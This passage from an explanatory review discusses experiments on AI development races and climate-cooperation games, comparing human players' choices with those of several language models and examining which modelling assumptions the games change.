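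Adding developers makes a short race worse, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) let developers race only against their neighbors in a network. Unsafe development became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had few, but it hardly changed when all had the same number. Leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, so the finding about unequal networks probably has little relevance to them.

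### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 of them finished. Each received £2 and a bonus of up to £5. The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but after the first round, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels. At 90%, a winner who played this way had about an even chance of losing everything.

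Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, a treatment the researchers added later. The difference from the 60% treatment is in the direction theory predicts, but it is small and may partly reflect who took part. About 69% of players in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference is not statistically reliable in an analysis that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

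An evolutionary model of the experiment predicts a much sharper response, with nearly everyone playing unsafe at 10% and 60% and almost nobody doing so at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the model to their data only by assuming that players barely favor successful strategies and often try others at random. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their play either.

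After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. Among players who had just played safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

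The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes people less careful, is also weak. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which the player had played unsafe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing unsafe.

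The effect of falling behind is hard to measure partly because a player's position in the race depends on past choices. A player can get a full step ahead only by playing unsafe two more times than the rival, so players who like taking risks tend to be in front. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. Assigning some players a head start at random would separate the effect of position from that of risk preference.

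### What language models did in the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game at the same three risk levels, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose unsafe development, along with the evolutionary prediction and the human results after the first round:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
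|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were more cautious than people on average, choosing unsafe development 33% and 22% of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. If both players make the same choices, these are the more profitable ones at each risk level. But Opus 5 played against itself, so the experiment does not show whether it would still choose safe development against a rival that races.

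GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but it was not a good stand-in for people. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while each model's play varied less. Pham and colleagues grouped the games by their sequences of choices and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

A rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a weak predictor for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although each figure comes from only 30 races.

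Instructions mattered far more. Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Changing that attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and average payoffs 17%. Larger models may do better, but sensible-looking choices do not prove that a model can follow the race.

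### Language models in the climate game

Other language models have played the climate game itself. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five models under the rules of the 2008 climate experiment, with six copies of one model in each group, and varied the risk of losing everything from 0% to 100%. Four of the models contributed about the same at every positive risk, close to the fair share of 20 units out of 40. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though the money could protect nothing. Human groups, by contrast, had reached the target more often when the risk was higher.

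When the researchers asked which strategy would earn more, three of the five models mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered had more effect at zero risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, but Grok 4.20 still contributed almost everything it had.

Groups of identical models looked more reliable than mixed ones. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite models always reached the target. When a Qwen3 model replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The mixed groups usually failed because the Qwen3 model contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall.

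Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed exactly its fair share in the climate game, but it chose unsafe development between 63% and 84% of the time in the race. This shows that a model's behavior in the climate game is a poor guide to how it would race. It doesn't show that the race's prize made the model less cooperative, because the two games differ in wording as well as incentives.

### Which climate assumptions the experiments change

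The race game, with people or language models, drops most of the assumptions behind the climate result:

| Assumption | Race game | Climate game with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Players pay in from an endowment | Changed: playing safe gives up points and progress | Kept |
| Crossing only harms | Changed: the winner gets 100 points | Kept |
| The total counts, not who contributed | Changed: each player's risk depends on its own choices | Kept |
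| Players are many and alike | Partly changed: two players, or up to five in some language-model races, all starting level | Kept, except in groups that mix models |
| All have the same information | Kept: everyone sees all choices, progress and risks after each round | Kept |
| Nature fixes the threshold | Changed: there is no threshold, and safe rounds lower a player's risk | Kept, and everyone knows the target |

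The race game differs from the climate game in so many ways that nobody can trace a difference in their results to one assumption. It also keeps the assumption that players have equal information, which fits AI badly. Players responded to a rival's last choice because they could see it, but AI developers often can't see what their rivals have done.

### If the setback hit both players

The race game also differs from the feared AI catastrophe in that only the winner can suffer the setback, so coming second is a way to stay safe. If the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds and your rival always plays unsafe, you earn 6.8 points on average by doing the same. If you instead play safe in the first round and unsafe after that, you finish half a step behind, face no risk and keep 16.6 points.

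A developer can't escape a catastrophe by finishing second. If one draw decided the outcome for both players, staying safe against an unsafe rival would be worth 5.4 × (1 − p), and matching the rival would be worth 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. The risk cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so matching the rival is better however high the risk. When a setback affects only the player who took the risk, playing safe throughout becomes the better choice once the maximum risk exceeds about 92%.

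Han and colleagues also considered shared setbacks and found that they did not change the results for short races. This is probably because a setback in their model destroys only what players have earned in the race, and the loser of a short race has earned almost nothing. A real catastrophe would destroy much more. If each player also had 100 points from before the race, which a setback would wipe out, always playing safe against a safe rival would do better than always playing unsafe once the risk exceeded about 28%, instead of 52%. Against an unsafe rival, playing unsafe would still be better, as in the two-developer game.

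The private setback is a better model of the failures that led OpenAI to pause in 2026, because pausing hurt OpenAI but not its rivals.

### What small stakes can show

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment were students, and those in the race experiment were recruited online. Both groups stood to lose only a few euros or pounds that the researchers had given them. They played alone, for minutes, with all the rules on a screen. A developer's decisions involve boards, lawyers, investors and regulators, and the people making them could lose their company or, in a catastrophe, their lives. We therefore can't infer from the share of unsafe choices in the race experiment how careful OpenAI or the Chinese government would be.

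Experiments like these are more useful for testing whether a theory predicts behavior under the conditions it describes. The results mostly supported Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, since cooperation collapsed when uncertainty about the threshold was about as wide as they had predicted. The evolutionary race model predicted that people would play more safely when the risk rose from 60% to 90%, but they did not. That is a reason to distrust the exact risk levels at which such models predict that developers will hold back. Companies and governments may calculate more carefully than online recruits, so these models could fit them better, but nobody has shown that they do.

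Researchers can cheaply try many versions of a game with language models, but the models' answers depend so much on the instructions that they can't replace human players. The models may be useful for finding flaws in a design before researchers pay people to play it.

The race experiment also leaves open its most important question, whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Playing unsafe earns more points per round even without a race, so some players might have chosen it anyway. A treatment in which each player develops alone, with the same risks and rewards, would help settle the question.
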